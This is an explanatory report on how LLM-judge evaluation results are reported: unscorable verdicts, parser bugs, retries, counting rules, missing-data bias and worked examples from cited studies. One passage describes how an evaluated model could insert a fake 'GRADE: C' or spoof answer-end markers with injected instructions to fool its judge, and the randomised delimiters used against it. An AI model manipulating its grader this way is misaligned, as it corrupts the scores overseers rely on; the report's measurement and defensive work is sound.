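# Reporting LLM-Judge Evaluations: Unscorable Items, Sample Sizes and Judge Error Rates

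## How a judge's verdicts become a reported percentage

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the responses of another model, the evaluated model. Developers and researchers use judges to check factual accuracy, assess code and detect harmful content. They usually publish one percentage per evaluated model, the share of its responses that the judge gave a particular label, such as "unsafe". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe this as common practice and warn that the raw share generally differs from the share that human graders would have found.

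*Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes how its AILuminate safety benchmark grades a system. Testers give the system a set of prompts and record its responses, and specialised evaluator models then decide which responses violate a written standard. The percentage of violations determines the system's grade, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

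### Why language models do the grading

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it cannot easily mark a travel blog post or a page of medical advice, because many different answers are good ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using LLMs as judges to address this problem. Older metrics that compare a response's wording with a reference answer did not help with open-ended questions, and human evaluation was "exceptionally slow and costly". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two responses and compared its choices with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 crowdsourced ones. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did a lot to make LLM judges accepted, but it concerns preferences between two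 chatbot answers and does not show how well a judge spots unsafe content.

String matching can fail even on short factual answers. A program that searches for the correct answer, "Mars", will pass a response that says the answer is Venus, not Mars. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether two small models give up correct answers when a user objects. When they replaced string matching with a judge, 134 of 772 labels changed for one model and 170 of 792 for the other. They checked the judge by hand on difficult cases but had no full set of human labels, so some of the changed labels may be wrong.

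Using a judge saves a lot of human labour. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the practice at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asks a model hundreds of open-ended questions and typically collects five answers to each, with 100 to 400 words per answer. At 300 questions, that would be 1,500 answers for each new model, and the human graders typically have PhDs in the relevant field. So a judge grades every answer, and the experts typically grade only 50 answers per question set from a new system, to check the judge.

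### From prompt to verdict

Evaluators first choose the prompts, which limits what the final percentage can describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" for conversations that the company chose because its existing models were not yet handling them well. OpenAI therefore warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails on 10% of such prompts might fail far less often in ordinary use.

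The evaluated model then responds. Each response submitted for grading is an *item*, so 200 questions with five responses each make 1,000 items. An item can be lost at this stage, for instance if the connection to the model breaks before a response arrives.

Next, software inserts the response into a *judge prompt*. UK AISI's *Model Grading* sets out the standard template for Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. The template contains the original question, the response, a criterion (for example, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and instructions to reason step by step and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Safety tests often have no right answer to compare the response with, and in those cases the template contains a rubric, a general rule for what counts as a violation.

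The rubric can cause wrong verdicts. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's example judge prompt has four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect, and "N" for when the respondent declined to answer. Under this prompt, the judge must choose "N" if it is at all uncertain whether the respondent declined. Another team could reasonably set the opposite default and would then get different counts from the same responses.

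The response can also mislead the judge. An evaluated model might write "GRADE: C" into its own answer, or imitate the marker that ends the answer and add fake instructions after it. Inspect's default template therefore surrounds each field with markers carrying a random code, generated only after the response exists, so the response cannot contain a valid copy. A more ordinary error is for the judge to be persuaded by an incorrect answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the count fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 is long out of date and 20 trials are few, but on at least one of the problems, the judge was misled even though it could find the right answer when asked separately.

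The verdicts also depend on which model does the judging. If the person running Inspect names no grader, the framework defaults to the evaluated model, which then grades its own responses. Most providers' default settings also leave some randomness in a model's output, so the same borderline response can pass the first time it is judged and fail the second.

A program called a *parser* extracts the *verdict* from the text of the judge's reply. Inspect's parser looks for the last grade in the reply, because an earlier one may be part of the judge's reasoning or a quotation from the response. If it finds no grade, Inspect leaves the item without a score and does not ask the judge again. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, instead retries any reply that does not fit a fixed format and reports an evaluation failure only if the reply remains unreadable. The same judge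 could therefore leave more items unscored under Inspect's rule than under BenGER's.

Parsers also differ in strictness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges that compare two responses, the parser recognises "A", "B" and various expressions for a tie. It treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions as invalid, along with any reply longer than 10,000 characters. It never infers a verdict from free text, so a reply that explains at length why response A is better is still invalid if it lacks an explicit decision. This strictness loses some items, but inferring their verdicts would risk recording wrong ones.

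A bug at this stage can ruin a result even when the judge's verdicts are right. In a pilot run, Aamir and Bin Adil found that their judge had apparently returned 190 verdicts of "CORRECT", ten of "RETRACTED" and none of "INCORRECT", which gave a very small model 100% initial accuracy on trivia questions. They knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. The parser searched for the string "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains it, so the parser counted every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". A bug that flipped only one verdict in twenty would have been less obvious and would probably have gone unnoticed.

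Some pipelines avoid parsing the judge's reply. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. Software can compare the scores of the two permitted verdicts at the first step and take the higher. This takes little compute and never produces an unreadable reply, but it yields a verdict even when the judge was about to write something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this on small open-weight judges that compared pairs of responses. On one benchmark, three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. The researchers pooled 924 such pairs and swapped the order of the two responses. The first-token verdict flipped on 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write out its answer first.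 In nearly all of the first-token flips, the method had picked whichever response came first.

The loss of accuracy was mostly small, under one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs anyway. A pipeline that forces a verdict will always report no missing items, so their absence from a published result doesn't show that the judge could assess every response.

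### From verdicts to a percentage

The software calculates the percentage by dividing the number of items with the label of interest (the *numerator*) by the number of items counted (the *denominator*). The difficulty is in deciding which items to count. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect keeps an item in the denominator when the evaluated model's answer is wrong or badly formatted, but leaves it out when the judge's own reply is unreadable. In this report, a *scored item* has a usable verdict, and an *unscorable item* is one on which the judge ran but gave no usable verdict because it refused, abstained or replied unreadably.

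Researchers commonly leave such items out. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, filters out any item for which the judge of correctness replied with something other than "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers also rewrote that judge's prompt for reasoning questions to make invalid replies rarer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) excludes 30 of its 210 responses, one in seven, from every statistic because the judge's output did not parse into the ten clean verdicts required for each response.

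How many items drop out depends on the judge as well as on the responses. *SciIntBench* (2026), which measures whether models comply with norms of research integrity, used two judges to score the same 21,600 responses. It reports that GPT-5.5 returned 21,492 valid judgments and Claude Opus 4.7 returned 20,621, so 108 responses were missing from one denominator and 979 from the other. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers sometimes exclude invalid replies and abstentions, sometimes count them under a valid label, and almost never report this as a deliberate choice.

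Asking a question more than once can hide judge failures. Suppose a model answers a question twice, and the judge marks one answer correct but gives an unreadable reply on the other. Inspect's default averaging counts the question as fully correct and leaves the tally of unscored questions at zero. The failure is recorded in the detailed log but not in the summary.

The violation rate also depends on whether violations are counted per decision or per response. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, and 10% of responses violate only the first while another 10% violate only the second. Then 10% of the judge's individual decisions are violations, but 20% of responses contain one. Either figure could appear in a report as "the violation rate". For the same reason, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend naming the level of aggregation when reporting how well a judge agrees with people.

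### Checking verdicts against people

These counts don't measure whether the verdicts are right, so people must label some of the same items to check. A *reference label* is the label, usually a human one, that researchers compare with a verdict. A *validation set* is a set of items that have both a verdict and a reference label, which Lee and colleagues call a calibration dataset. For SciIntBench, three annotators used the judges' own rubric to label 1,000 responses, 200 from each of the five prompt framings.

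Describing a judge's mistakes also requires defining the *positive class*, the trait that counts as a "positive" finding. Below, it is always the trait the judge looks for, here an unsafe response, so a false positive is a safe response that the judge flagged. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, so their false positive is a bad response that the judge accepted, and readers must swap the terms before comparing figures. Inspect's documentation can cause similar confusion because its example judge prompt for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, uses "CORRECT" to mean that the trait is absent.

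The same invented example is used throughout. A team tests a chatbot for unsafe responses and tries to grade 1,000 of them with a judge. The judge gives a usable verdict on 900 and none on the other 100. It flags 180 of the 900 as unsafe. The team then draws a random sample of 300 from the scored responses, and people label each one as safe or unsafe.

| Group of responses | Count |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 |
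| Scored | 900 |
| Unscorable | 100 |
| Flagged unsafe, among the 900 scored | 180 |
| Labelled by people, from the 900 scored | 300 |
| True positives: judge says unsafe, people say unsafe | 45 |
| False positives: judge says unsafe, people say safe | 15 |
| False negatives: judge says safe, people say unsafe | 10 |
| True negatives: judge says safe, people say safe | 230 |

If the team follows the usual practice, it divides 180 by 900 and publishes "20% unsafe". A reader who sees only that line can't tell what the 20% is a percentage of, how many items it covers, or how reliable the judge was.

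## Wrong answers, missing answers, unscorable items and errors

In the running example, the judge gave no usable verdict on 100 of the 1,000 responses. A verdict can also be missing because the chatbot returned nothing, the connection to the judge dropped, or someone on the team removed the response afterwards. Only the chatbot's behaviour is evidence about the chatbot, so it matters whether a failure came from the chatbot, the judge, the scoring code or the operator (the person who runs the evaluation).

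### How Inspect classifies outcomes

In Inspect, a scorer is the code that turns a response into a score, often by calling a judge. Under UK AISI's scoring policy, a scorer has three main options. It can return a verdict, which counts in the denominator. It can raise an error, for example when a connection drops, and Inspect then logs the error and records no score. Or it can mark an item as unscorable ("unscored" in Inspect) by giving it the value NaN ("not a number"), which keeps it out of averages.

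The policy illustrates this with four items: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a scoring error and an unreadable reply from the judge. Inspect counts two items as scored and one as unscored, and reports an accuracy of 0.5 because one of the two scored answers is correct. The errored item is in neither count, so a reader has to find it in the log. *Coverage*, the share of attempted items that received a verdict, is 2 out of 4, but calculating it from the two summary counts alone would give 2 out of 3.

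The 0.5 also depends on the run's settings. By default, Inspect aborts the run at the first error, so the example assumes that the operator has set it to continue after errors. Another setting scores whatever the evaluated model had produced before an error interrupted it. With that setting on, if an error had interrupted the model on the third item and the scorer had marked the partial output incorrect, accuracy would have been 1/3.

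A score can also carry a reason code that identifies the source of the failure:

| Source of the failure | What happened | Inspect's record | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | Wrong answer | incorrect | Yes |
| Evaluated model | Answer not in the requested format | invalid_response_format | Yes |
| Evaluated model | Empty reply | no_response | Yes |
| Evaluated model | Refusal, if the scorer detects it | refusal | Yes |
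| Judge | No usable verdict | grader_failed | No |
| Scoring code or connection | Bug, crash or lost connection | error in the log | No |
| Operator | Removed the item after the run | excluded | No |
| Operator | Counted the item as an empty attempt after the run | zeroed | Yes, as 0 |

The operator's codes are valuable because removing items after seeing the results can easily raise a score, even when done in good faith. But reason codes are optional, and UK AISI warns that a missing code doesn't mean scoring succeeded.

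Repeated runs make the counts harder to interpret, because a question with one usable verdict counts as scored even if the judge failed on another answer to it. Suppose a team asks 1,000 questions twice each, and the judge fails on a random 10% of the 2,000 answers. About 180 questions lose one verdict and about 10 lose both. Only those 10 count as unscored after averaging, so the summary shows 1% of questions unscored even though the judge failed on 10% of answers. With five answers per question, the expected number of unscored questions is practically zero.

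Other ways of combining runs can count a judge failure as a wrong answer by the evaluated model. Suppose a model must answer correctly in at least three of five runs, and the judge returns only two usable verdicts, both "correct". Inspect then gives the question a 0. Only the per-run records give a reliable count of judge failures.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Inspect marks misformatted answers incorrect. This is reasonable if the format is part of the task, since other software might reject the same response. But the rule can make a model look incapable of something it can do.

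MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* measures how often a parser misses an answer that the response contains. MedVision is a benchmark on which models detect and measure features in medical images. Its published results come from a pattern matcher that accepts an answer only between a specific pair of tags, so it rejects a response that gives its measurements in bold text instead. The developers had a second language model reread every response from 18 models and look for the answer anywhere in the response.

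| Task | Responses | Rejected by the pattern matcher | Worst model | Success before re-parsing | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours and lesions | 43,938 | 23.0% | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

"Success" here means that the software obtained an answer, right or wrong. The 77.0% in the first row is what remains after the pattern matcher rejects 23.0%. On tumours and lesions, Llama-3.2-11B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. Almost all of its missing answers were therefore formatting failures, but its measurements could still be inaccurate.

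The second model works only as an extractor. It never sees the image or the correct answer, and it must quote the sentence containing the measurement. Software then finds that quotation in the original response and reads the digits from it, so the extractor can't introduce a number that the evaluated model never wrote. The extractor's result doesn't replace an answer that the pattern matcher already found.

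Two kinds of response still have no answer. In some, the evaluated model never gave one. Others are "undetermined" because the extractor failed. These make up about 0.4% of all responses, or roughly 2,000 of 496,000. The strict parser had grouped both kinds with the misformatted answers.

MedVision reports the strict and re-parsed results side by side. This seems right to me for any benchmark with a format requirement, because a hospital whose software depends on the tags needs the strict results, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model can measure a tumour needs the re-parsed ones.

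When a judge does the grading, the evaluated model's formatting matters less, because the judge can read an answer wherever it appears. However, the judge's own formatting can make its verdict unscorable. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of judge reliability, includes a run of 612 judge requests that all completed without a technical fault. A strict parser still rejected 211 of the replies because the judge had wrapped its structured output in Markdown code formatting. The parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under one wording of the criterion and 23 of 306 under another. The researchers did not strip the formatting, since that would have changed a rule they had fixed in advance. A more lenient parser might well have recovered most of these verdicts, so the number of unscorable items depends on both the judge and the parser.

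Other pipelines have few parsing failures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, made 486,620 grading calls, and fewer than 0.01% needed a more tolerant backup parser. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), score extraction failed on under 3% of replies for every judge. In more than half of those failures, the reply either hit the length limit before giving a score or gave the score in words.

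*PRIMEAPE* reports two separate measures: strict format compliance, the share of replies that follow the requested format, and the valid-verdict rate, the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovered. When judges assessed five criteria in one reply, format compliance averaged 76.9% and the valid-verdict rate averaged 90.5%, with individual judges' valid-verdict rates ranging from 62.7% to 100%. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed one criterion at a time, it followed the format in only 72.9% of replies, but the parser recovered 99.8% of its verdicts.

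Readers need the denominator to interpret the valid-verdict rate. *PRIMEAPE* expects five verdicts from a reply on five criteria, so a reply that gives only two has a rate of 40%. If the denominator were the number of replies containing any verdict, the three missing verdicts would not lower the rate. *PRIMEAPE* also counts invalid verdicts as errors when it scores the judges, which makes sense because the judges are the models under test. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical code, uses two denominators for the same results: it includes failed judgments in accuracy but excludes them from precision, recall and F1.

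### Empty replies, refusals and "cannot assess"

An empty reply normally counts against the evaluated model, but the model may not be at fault. MedVision's developers warn that a model whose responses often reach its length limit may have run out of space to answer. The operator sets that limit, so a high rate of empty or unfinished replies is a reason to check the settings before drawing conclusions about the model.

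A refusal by the evaluated model can count as a failure or a success, depending on the test. In an accuracy test, Inspect scores a detected refusal as 0 by default. In DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a benchmark of harmful requests, a refusal earns the full score of 1. Inspect has a separate label for responses with nothing to grade, but its default averaging converts that label to 0, so a low average could mean that the model often declined to answer or that it was often wrong.

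A refusal by the judge doesn't show whether the chatbot's response was safe or unsafe. Harmful prompts can trigger a content filter on the judge's side, and DataRobot marks the affected items as inconclusive. Scoring them 0 would label them "unsafe", and the chatbot would appear to have complied with harmful requests just because a filter had blocked the judge.

*JudgeSense* (2026) gives another reason to keep judge refusals separate. It tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when its prompt is reworded without changing the meaning. If refusals counted as a third verdict, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect consistency score. Counting them as disagreement would treat a pair of prompts as having conflicting verdicts when the judge had given at most one. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes pairs with a refusal, reports how many pairs remain, and separately measures how often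 rewording changes whether the judge refuses.

A judge may refuse in writing to grade an item, or the provider's filter may block the request and return an error code. Under Inspect's rules, the written refusal would probably be recorded as an unscored item and the blocked request as a scoring error. Reporting them together makes more sense, because in both cases the item's content prevented grading, not a connection failure.

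A judge may also state that it cannot assess an item. This abstention is readable but contains no verdict, so the item is unscorable. An abstention is easy to confuse with a verdict that the evaluated model gave no answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, for example, one model mentioned the correct type of software weakness, later contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded "NONE", which was a valid verdict on the response, and the model rightly got no credit.

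Aamir and Bin Adil let their judge answer "CORRECT", "INCORRECT", "RETRACTED" or "UNCLEAR". "RETRACTED" describes something the evaluated model did, while "UNCLEAR" describes the judge's difficulty. They excluded both verdicts when counting how often answers flipped between correct and incorrect, and read all 11 of the excluded verdicts in their pilot by hand. This was cautious for their purpose, but a study of how often models back down would need to count the retractions.

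### What other tools do by default

Default settings in evaluation tools determine many of these choices. Microsoft's judge for AI agents assigns a score of 0 and records the error if grading still fails after all retries (*Grader*). Letta's *Rubric Graders* describes the same approach, with a score of 0.0 and an error message. Ragas, a library for evaluating LLM applications, returns NaN for the failed row. Promptfoo, another testing tool, keeps errors separate from passes and failures.

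Recording a zero when the judge fails makes some sense if a company uses the test to decide whether to release a system, because a judge failure shouldn't lead to a release. But the zero is misleading as a measurement, because it looks exactly like the score for a bad response unless someone reads the error message. An outage at the judge's provider could then look like a sudden, sharp drop in the evaluated model's performance.

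Defaults also change between versions. In an older version of the Ragas documentation, the default is to stop the evaluation with an error when a metric fails, while the newer default is to continue with a NaN. Reporting that an evaluation used the default settings is therefore not enough without the version number.

A parser can record a wrong verdict, which is worse than losing one. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge* contains a judge that is supposed to give a score of 0, 2 or 4. The code checks whether the reply contains the character "4" anywhere, then "3", and so on down to "0", and takes the first match. A reply of "0 out of 4" would therefore receive full marks. Because this failure of the scoring code still produces a verdict, a count of missing items would not reveal it.

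### What retries repair

Retries work well for temporary problems, such as a lost connection or a rate limit, and they help when a judge occasionally gets the format wrong. Suppose a judge fails at random on 10% of attempts. Out of 1,000 responses, about 100 are unscorable with no retries, 10 with one retry and 1 with two. Two reports on the same judge could therefore list 10% and 0.1% of items as unscorable because they used different numbers of retries. If the judge instead fails on the same 100 responses every time, retries change nothing. Reporting the number of failures after each round lets readers distinguish random failures from persistent ones.

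Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found the persistent kind in *AgentJudgeBench*, where six judges assessed how well five models planned sequences of calls to software tools. The evaluated model's output was unreadable for about 5.7% of the inputs overall, and for 15.6% with the smallest model, SmolLM3-3B. The researchers dropped these cases because they were testing the judges. A test of the five models would normally count them as failures.

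They counted the judges' null verdicts separately. After two rounds of retries, 10,498 remained, about 3.3% of judge calls in the main experiment. The retries had recovered under 5% of the persistent cases, so the researchers didn't run a third round. (Their headline total of 321,648 evaluations is exactly six times the 53,608 readable outputs, which leaves it unclear whether that total includes the null verdicts.)

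These null verdicts are also hard to attribute only to the model whose output failed, because the judge's reply failed but the evaluated model's verbosity contributed. They were concentrated on the longest outputs of two evaluated models, which came close to the maximum length that some judges could process. Verma and colleagues saw no reason to expect systematic bias, because the null verdicts were spread evenly across difficulty levels and types of task. This even spread is only partly reassuring, since long outputs may differ from short ones in quality.

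Retries can also change what the judge grades. When an error triggers a retry in Inspect, the framework can rerun the whole item, including the evaluated model's response. If scoring after errors is on, Inspect scores only the final attempt, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. If long responses tend to crash the judge, a rerun may replace them with shorter ones. Microsoft's tool instead changes the judge's input by sending up to two reminders within a session when the judge fails to submit a valid grade. It also allows up to two retries.

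Refusals need particular care because retrying until the judge gives a verdict removes them from the record. Suppose that on one response a judge would answer "unsafe" in 40% of attempts, refuse in 40% because of the content, and answer "safe" in 20%. With retries, the recorded verdict would be "safe" one time in three.

Studies handle retries quite differently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) allowed up to three attempts after a connection failure and recorded them all, but counted an invalid verdict as an error and never reran it for a better answer. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, did not retry malformed replies. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies panels of fact-checking judges, retried unreadable replies with the same prompt until none remained among 3,600 judgments, so its final count of zero doesn't measure how often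 the judges failed at first.

In the running example, suppose the team made one grading attempt per response, and the 100 unscorable items were 60 unreadable replies, 30 refusals by the judge and 10 abstentions. There were no scoring errors, and the operator excluded nothing. The team could report all of this in one line under its "20% unsafe" result.

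## How unscorable items change the result

The judge in the running example flagged 180 responses as unsafe, passed 720 as safe and gave no usable verdict on 100. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle such unscorable items: exclude them, recode them as one of the existing classes, or keep them as a separate class. Each rule has a different *estimand*, the quantity that a reported figure estimates.

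### Three counting rules

| Rule | Calculation | Published result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 180 / 900 | 20% unsafe | Only the responses that the judge scored |
| Recode as safe | 180 / 1,000 | 18% unsafe | All responses, if every missing verdict would have been "safe" |
| Recode as unsafe | 280 / 1,000 | 28% unsafe | All responses, if every missing verdict would have been "unsafe" |
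| Keep as a third class | 180, 720 and 100 out of 1,000 | 18% unsafe, 72% safe, 10% unscorable | What the judge returned for all responses |

Most readers will take "20% unsafe" to describe the chatbot's responses in general, which assumes that the 100 missing responses resemble the other 900. Reporting unscorable responses as a third class requires no such assumption, but readers can easily confuse its "18% unsafe" with the 18% from recoding, which implies that the other 82% are safe.

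Recoding missing verdicts can raise or lower a score, depending on how the criteria are worded. If a team recodes every missing verdict as "criterion not met", the chatbot looks safer than it may be on the criterion "the response contains dangerous instructions", but worse on "the response warns the user of the danger". Scores from a rubric with both kinds of criteria would contain errors in both directions.

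The same rules change how accurate the judge itself appears. Rao and Callison-Burch show this with an invented table of 100 items, on which both the people and the judge may decline to decide:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| People: not met | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

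Exclusion removes the 30 items on which the judge or the people declined. They agree on 50 of the remaining 70, so the judge's accuracy is 0.714.

Recoding "cannot assess" as "not met" returns the 30 excluded items to the calculation, and 20 of them count as agreements. On ten of these, both sides chose "cannot assess". On the other ten, one side chose "cannot assess" and the other chose "not met". Accuracy is therefore 70/100, or 0.700.

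With a third class, the only new agreements are the ten items on which both sides declined, so accuracy is 60/100, or 0.600. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, also falls, from 0.416 under exclusion to 0.394 and then 0.370.

Excluding unscorable items doesn't always give the highest accuracy. If the judge and the people had both declined on many more of the same items, treating "declined" as a third class would have given a higher figure. A team that picks its rule after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one, and a reader who sees only "71% accurate" can't tell whether it did.

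Recoding also discards information, because a judge that marks an item unscorable gets the same score as one that guesses "not met." Researchers who study *selective prediction*, in which a system may decline to answer, avoid this by reporting coverage alongside accuracy on the covered items. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting both for judges whenever a team excludes items.

### Worst-case bounds

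A team can also work out how much the missing verdicts could matter. The lowest possible rate assumes that the judge would have passed every unscorable item, and the highest assumes that it would have flagged them all:

- lower bound = flagged items / all items attempted = 180 / 1,000 = 18%
- upper bound = (flagged + unscorable items) / all items attempted = 280 / 1,000 = 28%

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of items without a verdict, which here is ten percentage points. The bounds cover the rate the judge would have reported if it had scored every item. They do not account for wrong verdicts, so the share of responses that people would call unsafe could still lie outside them.

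Suppose the judge scores all 1,000 responses from a rival chatbot and flags 190, or 19%. The rival looks safer than the first chatbot if the team excludes the first chatbot's missing verdicts (19% against 20%), but less safe if the team recodes them as safe (19% against 18%). The two chatbots tie if the judge would have flagged exactly ten of the 100 missing responses. The published percentages don't show whether the real number is above or below ten, so they aren't enough to rank the two chatbots.

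### A ranking that changed with the rule

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real systems in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*. They built DrugClaw, which answers questions about medicines by consulting regulatory and scientific databases. Its "linear" mode searches once and gives short, direct answers. Its "graph" mode organises the evidence, checks whether there is enough and sometimes searches again. The graph mode's answers are longer, and each makes several claims.

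The researchers compared both modes with five other systems on 3,772 questions. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b, marked each answer's correctness as "yes" (1), "partial" (0.5) or "no" (0). The main score, the Evidence Index, gives 40% of its weight to the judge's marks and 60% to measures of citation quality that don't use a judge.

Seven systems each answered 3,772 questions, for a total of 26,404 answers. Both judges gave readable verdicts on 22,471 of them, or 85%. DrugClaw's two modes, graph and linear, account for about 82% of the answers without readable verdicts from both judges. In graph mode, 47% of Llama's verdicts and 50% of gpt-oss's were unreadable. In linear mode, the figures were 30% and 35%.

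Wang and colleagues excluded unreadable verdicts from their main results, then recalculated the index in an appendix with every unreadable verdict counted as "no":

| System | Llama: exclude | Llama: count as "no" | gpt-oss: exclude | gpt-oss: count as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | **0.632** | 0.504 | **0.623** | 0.489 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | **0.548** | 0.591 | **0.512** |
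| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.446 |

Graph mode ranks first when unreadable verdicts are excluded. When they count as "no", linear mode ranks first and graph mode falls slightly below GPT-5 without tools, under both judges. A DrugClaw mode leads under either rule, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but counting unreadable verdicts as "no" shrinks the lead over GPT-5 from 0.119 to 0.035 under Llama and from 0.129 to 0.022 under gpt-oss.

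The index also understates the change in the judge's marks, which make up only 40% of the index. Its formula implies that under the stricter rule, linear mode's correctness score with Llama as judge drops from 0.656 to about 0.46. DeepEvidence, a research agent with almost no missing verdicts, scored 0.461, so DrugClaw's large lead in correctness disappears.

The stricter rule isn't correct either, because an unreadable verdict is not evidence that an answer was wrong. That rule gives the lower bound, and counting every unreadable verdict as "yes" gives the upper bound. For the Llama judge, the upper bound is about 0.69 for graph mode and 0.67 for linear mode, while GPT-5 stays at about 0.51. Linear mode therefore beats GPT-5 on this index whatever the missing verdicts would have been. Graph mode may or may not beat GPT-5, and the data don't show which of the two modes scores higher.

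Wang and colleagues also report a very high kappa of 0.88 between the two judges, calculated only on the 22,471 answers for which both verdicts were readable. This is good evidence that the judges agree when both produce a readable verdict, but it doesn't measure how often both do. For graph mode, the judges gave the same readable verdict on 1,745 of 3,772 answers, or 46%.

### When exclusion is harmless

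Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, according to what makes a value go missing.

Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if the chance of losing one is the same for every item. This would happen if the judge's server dropped one request in ten regardless of content. The scored items are then a random sample of all the items, so excluding the others loses some precision but introduces no bias.

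Verdicts are *missing at random* if the chance that one is missing depends only on things the team has recorded, such as the length of the response. The name is confusing, because the missing verdicts may follow a strong pattern. If the chance depends only on length, the judge is as likely to fail on a safe response as on an unsafe one of the same length.

Verdicts are *missing not at random* if the chance that a verdict is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything the team recorded. This happens, for example, when a content filter blocks the judge from reading dangerous text.

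Excluding unscorable items can give the wrong rate even when verdicts are missing at random. Suppose that half of the 1,000 responses are short and half are long. The judge scores all 500 short responses and flags 60, or 12%. It scores 400 of the long ones and flags 120, or 30%. Exclusion gives a rate of 180/900, or 20%, but this underweights long responses, which are half of the total and only 44% of the scored items. If the 100 missing long responses resemble the other long ones, the judge would have flagged 30 of them, for a rate of 210/1,000, or 21%. The team can make this correction because it knows how long each response is.

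No such correction is available when the judge fails because a response is unsafe. Let *p* be the share of all responses that are unsafe, *a* the judge's coverage of unsafe responses and *b* its coverage of safe ones. Even if every verdict that the judge gives is right, exclusion yields

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

This equals *p* only when *a* and *b* are equal or when *p* is 0 or 1. If the judge scores a smaller share of the unsafe responses than of the safe ones, the published rate is too low. The team can't calculate *a* and *b* from the verdicts alone, because it doesn't know which of the missing responses were unsafe.

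### Which items judges fail to score

The published evidence suggests that verdicts rarely go missing completely at random. In the DrugClaw study, both judges gave readable verdicts on 50% of graph mode's answers. If they had failed independently, the figure would have been about 27%. The two failure rates allow a maximum of about 50%, so the judges must have failed on almost the same answers. The cause was probably something in those answers or in the way the researchers' code handled them.

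Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, provide the clearest evidence, because they had human labels for the items that a judge refused. They asked four chatbots questions designed to test respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two experts labelled the responses, and four language models then judged the 3,356 responses labelled clearly "aligned" or clearly "misaligned". One of the judges was Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, whose safety filter often returned an error instead of a verdict.

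With the simplest prompt, Fanar judged 1,772 of the 2,258 aligned responses (78%) but only 406 of the 1,098 misaligned ones (37%). By the human labels, 33% of all the responses were misaligned, but only 19% of those Fanar judged were. So even if all of Fanar's judgments had been correct, excluding the responses it didn't judge would have cut the measured misalignment rate by almost half.

Fanar also missed many violations among the responses it judged. It flagged 128 of the 406 misaligned responses it judged (32%), which is 12% of all 1,098 misaligned responses. More detailed prompts only slightly increased the number of responses it judged, from 2,178 to 2,237 with written rules and to 2,193 with worked examples.

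Raad and colleagues also give the counts for each evaluated chatbot, which show how selective refusals can distort a comparison:

| Evaluated chatbot | Misaligned, by human label | Coverage by the Fanar judge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13% | 73% |
| Fanar | 20% | 86% |
| Gemini | 42% | 55% |
| Grok | 48% | 56% |

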